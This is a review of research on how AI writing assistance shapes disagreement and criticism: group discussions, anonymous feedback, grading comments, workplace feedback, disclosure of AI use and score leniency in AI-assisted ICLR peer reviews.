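Huq and colleagues tested how AI writing suggestions affect disagreement by having 711 Americans discuss a divisive political topic, such as immigration or gun control, in groups of three or four. The discussions ran for four three-minute rounds, and participants could change groups after each round. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model either to argue the participant's own position firmly ("individual" assistance) or to acknowledge other members' views and look for common ground ("relational" assistance).

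AI wrote 45% of the messages under individual assistance and 37% under relational assistance, and participants sent 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them. On a scale from −1 to 1, messages became more positive by 0.05 points with individual assistance and 0.14 with relational assistance. The increase under individual assistance is surprising, since the model had instructions to reinforce the participant's stance "even if it is divisive".

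Relational assistance also kept people with different opinions talking to each other. The correlation between the opinions of people in the same group fell by 0.135 over the four rounds, but stayed level or rose slightly among people writing unaided. Individual assistance had no significant effect on this correlation. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers only displayed advice to acknowledge others' points and use a cooperative tone. Messages became slightly more positive, but the groups did not become more mixed in opinion.

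Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated position at any point, but readers may have found the disagreement harder to see. In Huq and colleagues' examples, a participant who opposes stricter immigration rules gets different suggestions depending on the group. When the others disagree with the participant, the relational assistant suggests first agreeing that children's safety matters and then adding that "supporting migrants can enrich our community", so a reader can probably tell which side the writer is on. When the others share the participant's view, it suggests "balancing empathy with robust safety measures", which either side could have written.

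Tone also revealed less about how much people disagreed. When people wrote unaided, their messages were 0.028 points less positive for each point, on a seven-point scale, that their opinion differed from those of the rest of the group. Under relational assistance, the drop was only 0.002 points. The difference between the two figures was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the study didn't ask readers to guess each other's positions. Still, the pattern fits the prediction that polishing removes a signal of disagreement, even as it makes people more willing to keep talking.

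That loss matters more to a team that has to decide by Friday whether to launch a product, because the team needs to know who thinks the launch will fail.

### Hiding who the critic is

People who fear retaliation may care more about staying anonymous than about sounding kind. Writing style can identify an anonymous author. *Paraphrasing For Safety* (Oesterwind, 2026) tested whether AI paraphrasing makes people feel safer when they review an employer online. In an experiment with 90 participants, the paraphrasing tool made them feel more anonymous and less worried that the review could hurt their careers. Both perceptions were associated with greater psychological safety, the belief that speaking up won't bring negative consequences.

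The study measured these perceptions, not what people went on to disclose. Someone who feels safer might describe a manager's misconduct in more detail, or might write the same cautious review with less anxiety. The feeling of safety could also be partly mistaken. Van Nuenen's attempts to match rewritten stories to their originals suggest that AI hides much of a writer's style, but a paraphrase that keeps the facts may keep the ones that identify her. If she describes a meeting that only three people attended, her boss may be able to identify her without recognizing her style.

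An assistant can also hide a critic's identity by presenting her view as its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried this with 96 Koreans in 24 groups. In each group, three "seniors" and one "junior" used an anonymous online chat to discuss whom to promote to team leader or which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors toward a safe choice and the junior toward a bold one. The researchers told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, so disagreeing seemed risky.

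Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it a private message, which it paraphrased and posted as if the idea were its own. The seniors knew that an AI was taking part, but not that it might be speaking for the junior.

The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more open and left juniors more satisfied. Letting juniors send arguments privately through the AI increased their participation, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which reports on the same experiment, attributes this to juniors watching the group ignore their arguments. Seniors discounted the AI's messages because no person seemed to be behind them.

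The seniors had some reason to do this. When a junior openly risks a bonus to disagree, the others learn that she means it. They can't infer anything about the plan from the mere fact that an AI objects if it does so on a schedule and has nothing to lose. The seniors could still have judged the argument on its merits, but relaying it through the AI had removed the evidence that a colleague believed it. The AI's style may not have helped either, since the researchers had designed it to ask gentle questions instead of contradicting people directly.

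Only 12 juniors used the private channel, and they were defending an opinion the researchers had given them. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, but the tasks had no right answer, so nobody can say whether that was a mistake. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports similar benefits from AI counterarguments among 48 people in 12 groups. Its design matches half of the larger experiment, so it probably describes the same sessions and adds no independent support.

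### Whether people comment at all

The best evidence that AI drafts lead people to give more feedback comes from a university course. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied 11 teaching assistants who graded homework in a machine learning class. The graders had to score each answer, but written comments were optional and had been rare. After a grader scored an answer, a browser extension showed either a draft comment written by OpenAI's o4-mini or a notice that no draft was available. The researchers randomly chose which of 2,828 answers got a draft. The graders could send the draft, edit it, write their own comment or move on.

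AI drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points, from about 21.7% to 32.5% judging by the study's counts. Students rated the comments equally useful in both conditions. Course experts who compared comments on answers with the same score generally preferred the AI-assisted comments because they were more specific.

Teaching assistants spent about 10 seconds longer per answer when they had an AI draft, because they commented more often and still had to check the draft. In interviews, they said the drafts helped them get started and put into words comments they already had in mind. This fits the release prediction for people who know what they think but can't easily phrase it. They commented more often on answers with drafts all semester, although they commented less and less in both conditions.

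More comments don't necessarily mean more criticism, since a comment on a correct answer may be praise. The graders were also writing to people they graded, so fear of the reader probably had little effect. And because the same people graded answers with and without drafts, some may have come to expect a draft and skipped the comment when none appeared, which would make the drafts look more effective than they were.

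*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) found in a randomized trial in a 354-student course that students revised their work better when the people giving them feedback had AI suggestions.

None of these experiments measures how many problems people raise with a boss or colleague with and without AI help. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026), a study in a global consulting firm, comes closer. It randomly varies whether about 2,000 consultants get no structured way to speak up, a survey designed by people, or a conversation with an AI, and it tracks the resulting process improvements and the consultants' well-being and performance. But an AI that asks employees what is wrong is more like the ICLR system than like a tool that polishes emails, so even a large benefit would not show that polishing helps people speak up.

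## Experiments with readers: how AI-polished messages are judged and challenged

When a colleague polishes a proposal with AI, reviewers may notice fewer of its mistakes or feel less free to point them out. People who receive AI-polished criticism may also doubt that the critic means it.

### Do reviewers challenge polished work less?

Atlassian, which sells workplace software, asked 903 office workers to review a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to the IT help desk. The researchers had planted two flaws in it. The proposal would create a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site rather than by a drop in requests. Each reviewer saw one of three versions, chosen at random: a rough draft, an AI-polished draft, or the polished draft marked "Status: Early Draft" with a request for feedback.

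Reviewers who saw the unlabeled polished draft were 22% less likely than those who saw the rough draft to flag the missing plan, 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success, and 18% less willing to give feedback. They were also 1.7 times as likely to think the author had put in a lot of effort and 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finished.

Atlassian reports only these relative changes, not how many reviewers caught each flaw in the rough draft. If half the reviewers noticed the missing plan in that draft, a 22% drop would leave 39%. The chance that three independent reviewers would all miss it would then rise from 0.5³ = 12.5% to 0.61³ = 22.7%, and the team would need a fourth reviewer to lower it to about 14%.

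Atlassian gives no margins of error either. With about 300 reviewers per version, the drop from 50% to 39% would have a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. If 50% of reviewers had caught the wrong measure of success in the rough draft, a 15% relative drop would be only 7.5 points, which chance could explain. If 80% had caught it, the drop would be 12 points, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

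Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished draft and read it 31% more slowly, which seems at odds with Atlassian's explanation that polish makes readers less careful. Judging from those figures, the polished draft was probably also longer, by very roughly 10 to 25%. Polishing had added formatting and business language as well as correcting the grammar, so the flaws may simply have been harder to find.

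The label can help separate these explanations because it left the proposal's text unchanged. It cut the share of reviewers who considered the draft highly finished from 37% to 21%, and reviewers' willingness to give feedback returned to the level for the rough draft. The author didn't lose credit for effort, which 69% of reviewers rated as high with the label and 64% without it. These results suggest that looking finished discourages criticism of a draft.

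It is less clear whether the label also helped reviewers find the flaws. Atlassian says the label almost entirely removed the effect of polishing, but gives no detection rates for the labeled draft. The request for feedback might also have caused most of the effect, since no group received the request without the label. This hardly matters to someone sending a draft, because adding both takes a few seconds.

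Managers and people over 45 flagged the flaws about as often in the polished draft as in the rough one, but entry-level workers and people under 30 flagged them far less often in the polished draft. Atlassian attributes the difference to experience. Because the subgroups were smaller than the full sample, a moderate drop among managers could have gone unnoticed. If the difference is real, polish most affects younger and junior workers, who already have the most reason to keep quiet.

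A language model coded the flaws from reviewers' written answers, so a reviewer who noticed a flaw but didn't mention it would probably have been counted as missing it. This means the experiment can't fully separate noticing a problem from being willing to raise it. In either case the author doesn't hear about the flaw, so the result for the organization is the same.

Some workers describe the same problem in their own offices. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), about 19% of respondents said colleagues had left them to check AI output. One complained of polished drafts whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics." *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues, without data, that reviewers of scientific papers face the same difficulty, because roughness used to show how much work had gone into a draft.

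Some warning labels would be unwelcome. Fourteen respondents in the co-worker survey objected to colleagues who sent unchecked AI text with a request to verify it. Someone who uses an "Early Draft" label is asking for an opinion on their own work, whereas these colleagues were asking the reader to do the checking they had skipped.

### Do people believe feedback that AI helped to write?

Most experiments on this question tell readers how a message was written and then ask what they think of the sender. Cardon and Coman (2025) showed 1,158 American professionals an email congratulating a team on meeting its goals. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes eight scenarios that varied in how much AI had contributed and whether the email came from the participant or a supervisor.

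When a supervisor had used AI only lightly, 83% of participants considered the supervisor sincere and 95% found the message professional, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* When AI had done most of the writing, only 40 to 52% considered the supervisor sincere and 69 to 73% found the message professional. Participants were more lenient about their own use of AI than about a supervisor's. They found the heavily assisted message no less effective, and many were comfortable with supervisors using AI for this purpose.

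The drop in sincerity may matter less for criticism the recipient can check than for congratulations, which contain little besides goodwill. But a manager's comment that someone "needs to communicate better" is harder to check, and the employee has to decide whether the manager really believes it. USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* reports that, in Cardon's other research, employees judged AI use more harshly in performance reviews than in routine messages.

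Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review from a supervisor. The supervisor praised the employee for meeting deadlines but asked for more attention to joint discussions and communication. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers randomly varied their description of how the supervisor had produced it.

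These are the average responses on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Supervisor wrote it | Supervisor wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, supervisor approved it | AI wrote it, supervisor changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Likelihood of taking questions to the supervisor | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Effect on the relationship | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |
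| Effect on motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |

Feedback written entirely by AI did clearly worse than the supervisor's own on all four measures. One possible explanation other than prejudice against AI is that when a supervisor forwards AI feedback unchanged, the employee has less reason to think the supervisor has noticed a problem at all.

AI-polished feedback did much better, with no statistically significant differences from the supervisor's own feedback. But each group had only 42 to 56 people. For the intention to correct the mistake, the observed gap was 0.46 points, and the statistics Marót and colleagues report imply a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no penalty for polishing to a penalty of about one point.

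The experiment has other weaknesses. Only 64% of participants could correctly say afterwards how the supervisor had produced the feedback. Among those who could, the effects were generally larger and more of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks. Participants also said what they would do about an imaginary review instead of correcting a real mistake.

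A larger experiment was less favorable to polishing. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested 547 people and found an "AI penalty" for messages written with AI assistance as well as those written entirely by AI.

### Why AI labels may soften the blow of blame

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) argue that labeling a message as AI-assisted makes it weaker evidence of the sender's character, good or bad. In their experiments, participants imagined organizing a neighborhood fair with a friend named John. After others criticized the plan, John sent a message that either apologized or blamed the participant. Some participants saw a label stating that AI had helped write parts of the message.

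In the experiment on apologies and blame, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write like John, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. Khadpe and colleagues then calculated

score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating).

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence about whether John is warm or cold. Without a label, the apology averaged 0.75 and the blame 0.39, but both averaged 0.50 with the label.

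A second experiment, with 280 people, asked directly how warm John seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The label lowered his rating from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologized and from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked the participant. When he assigned blame, his rating was slightly higher with the label (4.22) than without it (4.08), but chance could easily explain the difference. There is therefore only weak evidence that labels make blame seem less cold, but better evidence that they don't make it seem colder.

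This is mildly encouraging for someone who has to criticize a colleague, because admitting to AI help may not make the critic seem much less warm if the message is unpleasant anyway. Across all the message types, though, the label lowered John's average competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09. About half of the reasons participants gave for his use of AI were that he needed help finding the words. Only 9 of the 145 reasons reflected badly on his character.

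The result also suggests that AI assistance may make candid messages less effective. If readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, they may also treat its anger or urgency as weaker evidence of how serious the problem is. Khadpe and colleagues asked only about character, so this is a guess.

### Readers rarely suspect AI unless someone tells them

All of these penalties depend on the reader knowing that AI was used. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what happens when readers don't know. They showed each of 647 Americans one of four emails written almost entirely by ChatGPT. The emails were a colleague's feedback on a marketing project, a thank-you note from a friend, and two job applications.

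The researchers told one group that the sender had written every word and another that AI had written the whole message. A third group learned that either was possible. The fourth group heard nothing about AI, as with most email. Everyone then rated the sender on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings on a standardized scale on which higher scores are better:

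| What readers knew | Average impression of the sender |
|---|---|
| The sender wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers who knew nothing about the message's origin rated the sender no lower than those who knew that a person had written it. For readers who had heard that either was possible, Zhu and Molnar estimated how strongly they suspected AI from how far their ratings fell toward the bottom score:

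(0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 19%.

For the colleague's feedback alone, the figure was 20%. The formula assumes that people average the two possibilities. They might instead have suspected AI more strongly but given the sender the benefit of the doubt, because falsely accusing someone seemed worse than being fooled.

The readers had good reason to be suspicious, since 46% had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment, run seven months later with 654 people, that used apologies, a dating profile and a social media post. The pattern was the same, and heavy AI users were no more suspicious than anyone else.

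This seems to conflict with the earlier survey by Purcell and colleagues, in which people thought others were quite likely to use AI tools for communication. But a person can believe AI use is common and still not think of it when opening a colleague's email. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, merely raising the possibility of AI use lowered the ratings.

The penalties found in experiments that disclosed AI use may therefore seldom apply at work. In the table above, the difference between messages known to be human-written and those known to be AI-written was 1.33 points. If senders admitted to AI use in one in twenty AI-written messages, and readers suspected nothing in the rest, the average penalty would be about 0.07 points.

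Some readers do become suspicious on their own. In the co-worker survey, 76 respondents, or about 8%, said stock formatting and phrasing were signs that nobody had reviewed a text. *Are you an AI?* (2026) studied clients of a crisis counseling service who suspected that their counselor was using AI. Counselors who acknowledged the doubt and reassured the client had much better results than those who avoided the subject.

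Readers can also suspect AI use in writing that people did entirely themselves. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) asked participants to judge writing samples from fictional freelancers and say whether they thought AI had helped. Participants gave lower ratings to writing they suspected was AI-assisted, and were less inclined to hire its supposed author. But the researchers asked about AI directly, so the experiments can't show how often readers would suspect it without being asked.

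Zhu and Molnar's first experiment dates from November 2024, and readers may have become warier since. Cardon expects skepticism to grow as AI text becomes harder to recognize. Molnar suspects that people are also more alert when the stakes are high, as in grading or hiring. If so, performance reviews are probably an exception to the general lack of suspicion.

### What unsuspecting readers conclude

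Readers who don't suspect AI use treat the style of an AI-assisted text as the writer's own. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. For each of three political questions, 1,501 British writers wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then were asked to edit an AI version until it reflected their view. They changed the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

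About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had written. On scales from 0 to 100, they found the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. They rated the writers 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. In another experiment, readers also trusted AI-assisted writers more, so AI help seems to raise trust when readers don't know about it, even though disclosing it lowers trust.

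The writers also became harder to tell apart. Those whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence from AI, while those who already sounded confident gained about 3, so the gap between them shrank by more than 15 points. A manager reading two AI-polished warnings might no longer see that one writer was sure and the other had only a hunch.

Findings about political opinions may not apply to criticism of a colleague's work, and readers who find a text more informative haven't necessarily learned more from it. AI also changed readers' impressions less when it started from a full paragraph, as in polishing, than when it had only a few notes or a numerical rating. The average change across the 0-to-100 scales was about 5 to 6 points for a full paragraph and 10 for the other two.

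Röttger and colleagues warned some of the writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but these writers edited the AI text no more often than the others and liked it just as much. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position also did not significantly reduce how much more extreme it made opinions seem.

### Disclosure helps the reader but costs the sender

If the colleague with the budget error knew that an assistant had reworked the note about it, he could at least ask how serious the problem was. Knowing might not help him much unless he asked, since a warning barely helped Chen and Chen's reader model recover the lost tone.

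Senders have little reason to disclose that they used AI. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which 961 American office workers judged a colleague by an email summarizing a business proposal. All of them read the same email, but those who also saw a note that the colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project. The penalty was smaller when the colleague said that AI had helped the team and the client than when the colleague said they had used it to save time. In workplaces that celebrate AI use, colleagues hardly thought less of AI users' effort.

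*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who already suspected it. So a sender may be trusted more if they don't disclose AI use, even when the reader suspects it.

Nearly 80% of workers in a separate Atlassian survey said they were open with managers and colleagues about using AI. But a worker can tell a manager "I use AI for email" without saying which emails or what the AI changed. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers most often disclosed AI use only when a client asked. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails."

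People in that study who were open to disclosure generally preferred to explain what the AI had done rather than attach a simple label. The experiment by Marót and colleagues gives some support for this, because "I wrote this and AI refined it" drew much better reactions than "AI wrote this." A fuller explanation can also make clear whose judgment the message expresses, as in "AI helped with the wording, but I checked the refunds myself and the total is wrong."

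Without disclosure, readers can still learn to take mild notes seriously, but only if they discover the errors they missed and connect those errors to the notes. If a client finds the double-counted refunds six months later, the colleague may not remember that anyone suggested another look.

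## Peer review: the largest public record of criticism written with AI

Most criticism at work is private, so researchers can't collect it in bulk or find out what the critics really thought. Scientific peer review is the best public substitute. ICLR, the machine learning conference that ran the trial of AI comments on reviews, publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Each review contains a written critique and a score, and three or four people usually review the same paper. Researchers can check whether reviewers who seem to have used AI judge a paper differently from its other reviewers.

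Reviewers enter the score separately from the text, so scores can't show whether AI makes criticism sound gentler. If AI-assisted reviews do have higher scores, either AI affected the reviewers' judgments or lenient reviewers are more likely to use AI.

### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Reviewers seldom say they used AI, so researchers have to infer it from the text. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) reports that some adjectives suddenly became common in ICLR reviews after ChatGPT's release. "Meticulous" appeared about 35 times as often as before, and "intricate" about 11 times as often.

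To turn such changes into an estimate, they took reviews from before ChatGPT, had a language model review papers under the same instructions, and counted how often each adjective appeared in each set. Let P be the probability of a sentence's adjectives in human writing, and Q their probability in AI writing. In a mixed set of reviews, the probability is

(1 − α) × P + α × Q,

where α is the share of AI text. The estimate is the value of α that makes the observed sentences most likely.

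For example, suppose "meticulous" occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 35 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it occurs in 4.4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new set of reviews, α is (4.4 − 1) / (35 − 1) = 10%. The real method uses all the adjectives at once.

Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews. They found no significant increase in AI text in reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals. Their estimates were off by less than 2.5 percentage points on test sets with a known share of AI text. Reviews that ChatGPT had only proofread barely raised the estimate, but reviews it had expanded from bullet points counted almost fully as AI text. The method therefore detects heavy rewriting, even when all the opinions came from a person, and mostly misses light corrections.

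Estimating AI use from word frequencies is much less reliable for a single review, which may contain only a few words that suggest AI use. Sharma, Joachims and Dean nevertheless used this method in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) to classify individual reviews as AI-assisted if their estimated share of AI text was above 15%. They took their word frequencies from computer science abstracts, not reviews, and from text by OpenAI's models, so they may have missed reviewers who used Claude or Gemini.

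Random mistakes of this kind make a score gap look smaller than it is. If 20% of the reviews classed as AI-assisted had no AI help, and 10% of the others did, the measured gap would be 70% of the true one. Other mistakes could create a gap where none exists. The word "commendable" became far more common after ChatGPT's release, but a reviewer who likes a paper might well use it without any help. A detector that relies on such words could misclassify favorable reviews as AI-assisted.

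### Comparing reviews of the same paper

Sharma, Joachims and Dean analyzed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and two similar conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They classified about 27% of ICLR 2025 reviews as AI-assisted, nearly double the share a year earlier, but only 3% of the papers.

In the ICLR data for 2024 and 2025, reviewers could give a paper 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, with 5 just below the line for acceptance and 6 just above it. On papers without detected AI use, scores averaged 5.37 in AI-assisted reviews and 5.12 in other reviews. AI-assisted reviews had fewer harsh scores, and their scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.55 compared with 1.74 for other reviews.

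On papers that seemed to have been written with AI, the gap was 0.63 points, which could mean that AI-assisted reviewers favored AI-assisted papers or that those papers differed in other ways. To control for such differences, Sharma and colleagues compared the average scores from AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 ICLR papers that had received both. AI-assisted reviews were 0.24 points higher for papers without detected AI use and 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted papers. AI-assisted reviews were therefore still more lenient overall, but most of the apparent favoritism toward AI-assisted papers disappeared, and the evidence for what remained was weak (p = 0.058).

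AI-assisted reviews were lenient mainly toward weak papers. Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a rough guide to its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. When the set-aside score was 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than human ones. For better papers the gap was close to zero, and among accepted papers without detected AI use, AI-assisted reviews were 0.05 points harsher. This pattern makes it less likely that the detector was simply flagging praise as AI writing, because favorable reviews of good papers contain praise too.

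AI-assisted reviewers seemed to favor AI-assisted papers, partly because those papers are more common among weak submissions. Before ChatGPT, Benoît and colleagues measured a similar pattern, a kindness bias that was largest for the worst essays.

Area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, rely on low scores to reject weak papers. Sharma and colleagues found that 77.7% of human reviews and 73.8% of AI-assisted reviews gave a score on the same side of the acceptance line as the final decision. For papers with a set-aside score of 5, 92% of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision favored a paper the conference rejected. These figures are an imperfect test of accuracy because the reviews helped determine the decisions, and chairs may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written.

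An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller gap. It used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to estimate that AI had helped write at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews. The AI-assisted reviews scored the same papers 0.14 points higher than human reviews did, and 0.45 points higher when another reviewer had given the lowest possible score.

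The researchers also matched similar papers that had identical scores from all but one reviewer. A paper whose remaining review was AI-assisted was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than one whose remaining review was human. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

That may seem a lot for 0.14 points, which raises the average of four reviews by only 0.035. But acceptance depends steeply on the average. In a model of ICLR decisions by Sharma and colleagues, each extra point multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 28, so 0.035 points would multiply them by

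28^0.035 ≈ 1.12.

Russo Latona and colleagues found that an AI-assisted review multiplied the odds by 1.14, so the two studies fit together well.

### Rating compression

Rating compression means that scores cluster in a narrow part of the scale, which makes good and bad work harder to tell apart. A chair could correct for a reviewer who added one point to every score, but a reviewer who is generous only to weak papers narrows the gap in scores between weak and good papers. A scale with six possible scores makes this worse, because two opinions that have moved closer together may end up as the same score.

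To measure how much AI alone compresses review scores, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers. For papers without detected AI use, its scores averaged 1.62 points higher than human reviewers' scores. Almost all of its scores were between 6 and 7 regardless of the paper's quality, so they would have been little help to a chair choosing among papers.

The AI-assisted reviews that people submitted were only 0.24 points more generous than human ones, about 15% of GPT-4o's excess over human reviews, and their scores still rose clearly with quality. Keeping a person involved therefore seems to prevent most of the compression, but the study can't show what that person did. Some reviewers may have lowered a score the AI suggested or asked it to be tougher. Others may have formed their own opinion and used AI only to write it up, in which case there was no compression to correct.

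The leniency of AI-assisted reviews may not always come from the AI, judging by meta-reviews, the final summaries in which area chairs explain their recommendations. Among papers with similar scores, those with AI-assisted meta-reviews had 24% higher odds of acceptance. Yet when GPT-4o read the reviews of 230 papers and made its own recommendations, it recommended accepting only 19% of them, while the conference had accepted 47%. Perhaps chairs use AI more often for acceptances because those are easier to write up than rejections. If reviewers also use AI more often when their verdict is favorable, that could explain some of their apparent leniency.

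### Why the score gaps differ

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives a later estimate, based on a detector made by the company Pangram, that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were AI-generated. These reviews didn't necessarily break the rules, since ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used Pangram's classifications to compare reviews of about 9,000 papers, each with one review classed as fully AI-generated and one classed as fully human. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human reviews. The study's abstract describes the gap as a full point, but these averages differ by 0.30.

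| Study | What counted as an AI review | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Russo Latona and colleagues | ICLR 2024 reviews flagged by GPTZero | 0.14 |
| Sharma and colleagues | ICLR 2024 and 2025 reviews with more than 15% AI text | 0.24 |
| *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* | ICLR 2026 reviews classed as fully AI-generated | 0.30 |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4o reviews of ICLR 2025 papers, with no person involved | 1.62 |

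(The figures from Sharma and colleagues are for papers without detected AI use.)

The gap grows as AI does more of the reviewing, but the studies also differ in other ways. Their detectors make different mistakes. Samples with more weak papers should show a larger gap, because AI-assisted reviews are most generous to weak papers. ICLR also changed its scale in 2026 to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so a point does not mean quite the same thing as in earlier years.

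It is more surprising that the 2026 gap was so small compared with GPT-4o's. Even reviewers who let AI write the whole text may have chosen the score themselves. Pangram may also have classed some heavily rewritten human reviews as fully AI-generated. Or the models reviewers used in 2026 may have been stricter than GPT-4o.

### Some models are much more lenient than others

Two comparisons from August 2026 show how much the choice of model matters. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 ICLR 2026 papers. The conference had rejected 100 of these, accepted 100 as posters, and chosen the other 100 for talks, a distinction it gives to very few papers. These are the median scores:

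| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini was lenient throughout. Claude and GPT-5.4 didn't differ significantly from human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but they were harsher on the best papers. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. None clearly separated talks from posters, and none used the lowest or highest score, although human reviewers used both.

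The comparison between posters and talks favors the human reviewers. Their scores are averages of several opinions, so they can take values such as 5.33, while each model gave one score in steps of two. A model that would have scored a talk slightly above a poster on a finer scale could have given both a 6. The conference also used the human scores to help decide which papers deserved a talk.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found more inflation in a sample of 50 ICLR 2026 papers. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 both gave 7.9.

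Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. The difference was 0.87 points for GPT-5 and only 0.09 for Qwen3, while Llama 4 scored the rejected papers very slightly higher. GPT-5's scores therefore differed from the human scores largely by a shift of about 2.5 points, and the correlation between the two was 0.62. Llama 4 hardly distinguished between papers, since it gave nearly every one an 8 and its scores had a correlation of −0.01 with the human ones.

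Telling a model to be critical may not be enough to prevent this. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5 mini to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths, and gave it an example paper for each score. The model still rated weaker papers higher than human reviewers had, though its ratings of strong papers were closer to theirs.

Results about AI reviews can therefore go out of date quickly. For a typical rejected paper, an ICLR 2026 reviewer who copied GPT-5.4's score would have added no leniency, while one who copied Gemini's would have added about two points.

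### What the reviews discuss

A review can contain serious criticism even when its score is too high. Fichtl and colleagues used another model to split the reviews into separate points and rate how serious each human criticism was. GPT-5's reviews included 46% of the human criticisms rated essential, compared with 34% of the recommended changes and 12% of the minor ones. Qwen3's reviews included 26% of the essential criticisms, and Llama 4's 22%.

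GPT-5 managed this partly by writing longer reviews. Its ICLR reviews averaged about 3,400 words and made a median of 36 points, compared with about 450 words and 11 points for a human reviewer. When Fichtl and colleagues limited its reviews to the number of weaknesses a person would typically raise, it covered about as many of the human reviewers' criticisms as another human reviewer did. An author who receives 36 points and a score of 7 still has to work out which points could get the paper rejected.

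Llama 4's reviews were also warmer. Of its 50 reviews, 47 contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. An author could easily take such praise to mean that the criticisms were minor.

*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the content of reviews submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. AI-assisted reviews were longer than the others from the same years. At ICLR, they also devoted more of their text to summarizing the paper and less to its originality than reviews from just before ChatGPT. A summary can show that the reviewer understood the paper, but the authors learn little from it.

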